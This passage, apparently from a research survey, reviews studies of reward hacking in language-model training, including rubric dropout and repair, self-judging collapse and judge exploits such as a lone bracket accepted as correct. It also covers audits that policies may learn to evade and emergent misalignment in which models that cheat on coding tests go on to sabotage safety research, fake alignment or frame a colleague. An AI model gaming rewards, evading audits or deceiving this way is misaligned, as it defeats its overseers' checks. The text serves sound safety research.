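In the warfarin example, hiding two of the five criteria leaves ten possible rubrics. The padded answer wins under five of them and the honest answer under the other five. GRPO divides each lead by the spread of the scores, so if these are the only two answers in the group, the winner gets the same credit however narrow its lead. Dropout therefore removes the consistent incentive to pad, but on average it doesn't favour the honest answer either.

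Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Dropout, which hides some of the rubric's criteria, raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 by up to 3 percentage points on a difficult subset of HealthBench and up to 7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

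Dropout helped more by slowing the decline in the gold score than by raising its peak. In the ResearchQA runs with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria hidden, and the late averages were 50.4 and 57.4. A developer who kept the best checkpoint from the run without dropout would have done better than one who used dropout and trained to the end. But finding that checkpoint requires regular scoring by the gold judge, which cost about twenty times as much as scoring by the training judge.

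Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Hiding similar criteria together raised the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguish the responses, did worse than using the rubric unchanged. Each condition had only one run.

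*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the response loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

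The repaired rubrics matched known preferences between pairs of responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed response. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures.

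Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the method needs many model calls per rubric, that a mistake in confirming a defect can end up in the rubric, and that their evidence about reward hacking is indirect. A model that generates hypothetical attacks may miss the ones a policy finds over hundreds of steps. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this by revising the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. A developer can similarly update a judge with feedback from experts.

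### Models that judge themselves

A language model can also judge its own answers. In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to a question, scores them, and learns to prefer the ones it scored higher. The same parameters produce the answers and the scores, so every update that changes how the model answers can also change how it scores.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. On a safety task, Llama 3.1 8B began with 85% agreement, and the quality of its answers, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds of training. The researchers then reversed some of the model's verdicts to lower the agreement. When initial agreement was 81%, quality hardly changed. At 72%, quality fell by 13 points, and at 17%,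 it fell to 11.6%.

Most of the quality loss at 72% came from the feedback loop between the judge and the policy. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, keeping the first round identical. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy and by 0.1 points when it stayed frozen.

A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, began with about 72% agreement, and even ordinary self-rewarding training lowered its quality from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. Choosing training questions to mislead the self-judge lowered quality further, to 39.9%, and rewording the questions for the same purpose lowered it to 32.1%.

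The proposed repair weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers. It raised the small model's result in ordinary training from 45.4% to 84.4%, which is still below its starting point. The threshold between improvement and collapse depends on the model and the task, and measuring agreement requires a better judge. A developer without a better judge therefore can't tell in advance whether a model will improve or collapse.

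### Rewards checked by a program

Some tasks don't need a language-model judge, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. A response's length, confidence or flattery doesn't affect the result, and the program's errors are usually easy to identify. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a program's grading of 200 responses to mathematical problems with their own. The two agreed on 195, and in the other five the answer was correct but not in the required format.

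Few of the qualities people want in an answer can be checked this way. A program could check whether the reply about warfarin recommends no more than the maximum dose of paracetamol, but not whether it gives a worried reader clear advice, leaves out something important or raises needless alarm. These qualities depend on the reader and the situation, and they can conflict.

Policies can also game a check run by a program, as Wen and colleagues' coding model did with its two simple tests. The check is exact, but passing it is only a proxy for what the developer wants.

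Some judges fall between these two kinds of reward. They compare a response with a known answer when the answer's form varies too much for a program to check. This narrows the task, but policies still exploit these judges. Some of them accept a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:" alone, as a correct answer. The judge most relevant here accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, although it was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%).

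Lyu and colleagues predicted which such trick a policy would exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the trick × how often the judge accepts it

If a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them are just a single bracket, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy earns about three rewards per step from this trick. The policy in these experiments almost never wrote such responses on its own, so the researchers planted 14 tricks in its fine-tuning data at different rates. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, but the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

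Measuring exposure took 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. The forecast doesn't cover what happens after the first trick. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When nearly every response in a group fails, an accepted trick receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would on easy problems. Removing the problems that a policy almost never solves would therefore reduce the risk, but the policy also has the most to learn from those problems.

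## Auditing and updating the reward during training, and checking the result

A reward model that passed every test can still go wrong during training, as the policy moves to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. In the invented case with the rare, overrated bluff, about 39 of 1,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses would pair a bluff with a correct answer. After training at λ = 0.1, bluffs make up 42% of responses, and about 487 of 1,000 fresh comparisons would be such pairs, which gives raters many more chances to mark the bluff down.

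Developers often work in rounds, a practice called iterated RLHF. They train the policy against the current reward model, periodically have a more trusted judge score a sample of the policy's responses, and stop when those scores fall. They then collect new judgments of the policy's current responses, refit the reward model and resume training.

This loop removes only the errors that the trusted judge detects. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a policy and its evaluator can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other.

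### Four rounds of refitting

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much the loop helps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy had 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, which let it move hundreds of nats from the reference policy.

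With each round, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed and the gold reward rose by less. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth, the gold reward stayed above zero at the same distance for policies that had restarted from the base policy each round.

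Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for refitting | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward used in training | Latest model, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; average and lowest score gained most from larger ones |
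| Starting point for the policy | Base policy, latest policy, or a blend of old and new parameters | The base policy was the most robust |

Keeping the comparisons from every round also meant having four times as much data by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help. But refitting on the latest round alone, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than a single round. The source of the responses therefore matters as well as their number.

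The starting point of each round mattered because an overoptimised policy is hard to repair. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round overoptimised again in the second, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had become so similar that training had little to select from. Blending old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but it couldn't repair the runs that had overoptimised most. Restarting from the base policy avoids the problem but requires repeating the training in every round.

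Average scores also understated the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the difference between them shrank early in each round and grew again at high divergence.

### Making expert judgments go further

In that experiment, a model supplied the labels at little cost. Ye and Benton asked how few judgments the loop needs when each one is expensive. They used the earlier story-writing and experiment-planning tasks, with a stronger Claude model as the expert and a copy of the policy before training as the weak judge.

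Ye and Benton first found the largest gain available by training directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, and took on the order of 100,000 scored responses. Even the expert's scores were not a safe target, because further training on them made the outputs lose their variety, so Ye and Benton stopped those runs early by hand.

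The table gives each method's result as a share of that gain, and compares its use of expert judgments with that of direct training.

| How the judge learns from the expert | Task | Share of gain recovered | Expert judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't | Stories | 8% | Checks only |
| It doesn't | Plans | 39% | Checks only |
| Rewritten rubric | Stories | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
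| Rewritten rubric | Plans | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback | Stories | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more written feedback | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback | Plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The figures for the unchanged weak judge already reflect some help from the expert, who scored the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last checkpoint before the score fell.

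A strong model rewrote the rubric after reading ten responses along with the expert's and the weak judge's assessments of them. It wrote 20 candidate rubrics for stories or 10 for plans, and the researchers averaged the scores from the three with the highest advantage correlation. They trained for 50 steps at a time, had the expert score 100 responses, and rewrote the rubric if the average score had dropped by more than a standard deviation. They used most of the expert's judgments for these checks and for choosing between rubrics.

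Rewriting the judge's instructions helped little after the first time. Once the policy had trained against a judge, new instructions seldom brought the judge's agreement with the expert back to its original level. For plans, the whole procedure did no better than leaving the weak judge unchanged.

Fine-tuning changed the judge's parameters instead. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 of the expert's written assessments and added 1,500 assessments of the policy's latest responses after every 500 steps. Starting with too few assessments made the judge agree with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning.

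The benefit came from the expert's written comments. Judges that learned from these comments without the scores did as well as judges that had both. A judge fitted only to the scores had as much data as the largest version, yet the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps in every round. This suggests asking experts for written reasons, and doing so before they score, as Ye and Benton did, because Wu's experiment showed how unreliable explanations given afterwards can be.

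Ye and Benton also restarted training from the base policy with judges taken from different rounds. Near the base policy, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well, so testing them on the base policy's responses would not have shown which was better. After several hundred steps, the later judges agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. Policies trained with judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the policy trained with the judge that had seen only the base policy's responses did not.

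Even with 20 times fewer assessments, stories would still require about 7,500, or 1,250 hours of work if each takes a person ten minutes. Human experts may also be less consistent than a single language model, which would make their judgments harder to learn.

### Putting the trusted score into the reward

Ye and Benton's expert influenced training only through the judge. An audit is more direct, because the trusted score replaces the proxy reward for a sample of training responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested audits on a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy. A response that escaped the audit earned its proxy reward, and an audited response earned

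audited reward = gold reward − F × max(0, unsupported reward − τ)

The tolerance τ is the level of unsupported reward that 10% of the base policy's responses exceeded, and F sets the size of the penalty.

If each response is audited with probability p, and the fine is F times the excess over the tolerance, the average fine is p × F times the excess. Wang and colleagues held p × F at 1, so the fine multiplier F was 50 when they audited 2% of responses, 20 for 5% and 5 for 20%. Gary Becker's economic theory of crime predicts that a rare severe penalty deters as well as a frequent mild one when the expected fine is the same.

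Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.7. Its unsupported reward of 1.2 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. An audit lowers its reward to −24.2 when F is 50 and to −1.7 when F is 5. The average fine is 0.5 either way, but fines are much larger and less frequent when F is 50.

The two schemes also differ greatly in how much auditing they require. Each training step used 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 responses. The last row is based on an assumed five minutes of auditor time per response.

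| | 2% audited | 20% audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits per step | about 10 | about 102 |
| Prompts with at least one audited response | about 10 of 64 | about 53 of 64 |
| Audits over 600 steps | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| Auditor's time per step | 51 minutes | 8.5 hours |

The higher rate is practical only when a model does the auditing, as it did here, because people could hardly keep up. Checking 100 responses every 50 steps to decide when to stop training takes only 1,200 judgments over the same run.

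Audited runs were trained partly on the gold reward, so Wang and colleagues used two Gemma judges to measure success instead. The judges, from a model family unrelated to the policy's, compared each final policy's answers with the base policy's on 300 prompts.

| Training | Win rate over the base policy | Capture index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
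| 5% audited, F = 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% audited, no fine | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every response | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Length penalty, no audits | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two proxies, no audits | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined responses dominated each update when audits were rare. At a 5% audit rate, audits raised the win rate over no audits by 4.3 points with the fine and 1.4 points without it, so most of the benefit came from the fine.

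Most of the improvement came from raising the share of responses audited from 2% to 5%. Raising it to 20% required four times as many audits and added another half a point, well within the variation between runs. On these figures, a developer with a limited budget would do better to audit about 5% of responses than 20%.

Targeted audits checked a response whenever the main proxy scored it much higher than a Llama proxy did. They had the best win rate of the partial audits but used more audits than planned, with the audit rate rising from 5% to 8.2% because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, targeted ones gained 0.26 points and random ones 0.28. Ye and Benton similarly found that picking the responses on which the judge was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, was no better than picking at random.

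The policy can also learn to avoid audits when a fixed rule determines what gets audited. Under targeted audits, about 3.7% more responses fell just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Random audits have no threshold to avoid, and their cost stays fixed.

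The judges found that the length penalty and the mixed-family ensemble both produced worse answers than training without audits. The penalty shortened answers to 152 tokens, from 424 without it, and the ensemble lengthened them to 728. The ensemble had a higher gold reward than the unaudited runs, so a developer watching only the gold reward would have chosen the wrong model. The penalty and the ensemble had only two runs each, and all the audit results come from one small policy and one proxy.

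When a program supplies the reward, developers can directly fix the faults an audit finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that checked its training environments before and during a large run. It reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some public coding environments had leaked their answers, including one that left the correct fix in the project's version history.

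### Judging the finished model

By the end of training, the trusted judge's scores have been used to select the checkpoint and may have been part of the reward. They are no longer independent evidence of the model's quality, so the finished model needs a different judge. The obvious choice is a panel of language models from other families, although its members can make the same mistakes as each other.

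Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer to each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

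With k = 9 the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous, but a unanimous panel of nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

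More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

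That panel had a larger effective number but wasn't the most accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how much the judges' agreement adds to one judge's opinion, but a developer also needs to know how accurate the judges are. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating both accuracy and shared mistakes from a small set of trusted labels.

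These studies used ordinary questions and answers. A trained policy's answers are harder to check, because training favors wrong answers that its judge accepts, and other judges may accept them for the same reason. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen models on school mathematics using verdicts from a judge with no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled Llama and Gemma judges, and a strict panel of all three families still accepted 55% of them. The gap between pass rate and accuracy may be smaller for stronger policies, because Zhou suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

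Language-model judges also tend to favour related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. Some judges also overstated the accuracy of other models from the same company.

Human comparisons avoid errors that only language models share, but Wen and colleagues found that a trained model can mislead people too. Raters need sources, enough time to look up claims and an option to say they can't tell. They shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and they should see the answers in random order. Recording factual errors separately from preferences also helps, since raters can prefer a pleasant answer despite a mistake. About 400 comparisons on different prompts give a win rate with a margin of error of five percentage points.

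An average preference can hide rare failures, so the developer also needs probes for particular hacks. If none of 300 suitable prompts produces a given failure, its rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. The first probes can target problems found in earlier tests, such as invented entities and false premises.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, offer a way to extend the list. They raised a model's reward by repeatedly rewriting its instructions without changing its parameters. When the reward had a loophole, the resulting instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour and kept its legitimate gains. A developer could run the same search against a reward model and turn each exploit the instructions describe into a probe, though reinforcement learning may still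 find exploits that are hard to put into words.

Auditors can also practise on a model with a known fault. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so. If an audit misses this planted fault, the same method gives little reassurance about a model with unknown faults.

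### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

The checks described so far look for behaviour that the reward might have encouraged, but training can have wider effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment that used coding tasks with exploitable tests, taken from the company's production training. They told models about the exploits, in a prompt or in synthetic documents, and then trained them on the tasks. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned, although the training had rewarded none of this.

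In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a trading assistant could get its role expanded by framing a human colleague for a legal violation. One model with 7 billion parameters did this in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. A control model trained without the exploits had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the effect of cheating in that model is harder to isolate. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed when its prompt described the exploits.

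A later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), found a clearer effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. In three kinds of evaluation, only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned.

Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, kept the cheating from leading to broader misalignment. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never had. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models. Teaching the same message beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, made misalignment worse. The models spoke well of reward hacking when asked, but their misalignment scores after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared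 with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. A model's stated view of reward hacking therefore doesn't reliably predict how the habit will generalise.

*Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat when only 1% of the example answers used in fine-tuning contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of tasks.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program checks. The typical exploit ends the program before any test runs, or copies the expected outputs into the code. This is plainly cheating, and in several experiments the prompt described it in advance. Learned rewards more often encourage changes of degree, such as longer answers, more headings and a more confident tone. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to models already associating reward hacking with misalignment before this training. If that is right,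 learning to add bullet points should do much less harm than learning to fake test results. The experiments don't show that ordinary overoptimisation of a reward model makes a language model malicious.

They don't rule it out for worse habits either. Some models trained on learned rewards invent facts or make up a usage policy to justify a refusal, which is closer to deception than padding is. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It trained models to win the approval of simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But this misbehaviour occurred in the tasks that earned the reward, so it doesn't show that misbehaviour spreads to unrelated tasks.

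*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides a setting that could help close this gap. It includes medical conversations that partly reward sycophancy, as well as a coding task with tests that the model can overwrite. It compares several remedies, including inoculation prompting and penalties for detected hacking, and the best performed about as well as training without the loophole.

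Until someone directly tests whether learned rewards that encourage one kind of misbehaviour lead to others, a developer who finds that a reward has encouraged fabrication or deception has reason to test the model for unrelated misbehaviour too, and to compare the results with the base policy's. If the model's results are worse, correcting the reward and restarting from the base policy is safer than training the same model further, because Wolf and colleagues found that later rounds of training often failed to undo what an earlier round had taught.
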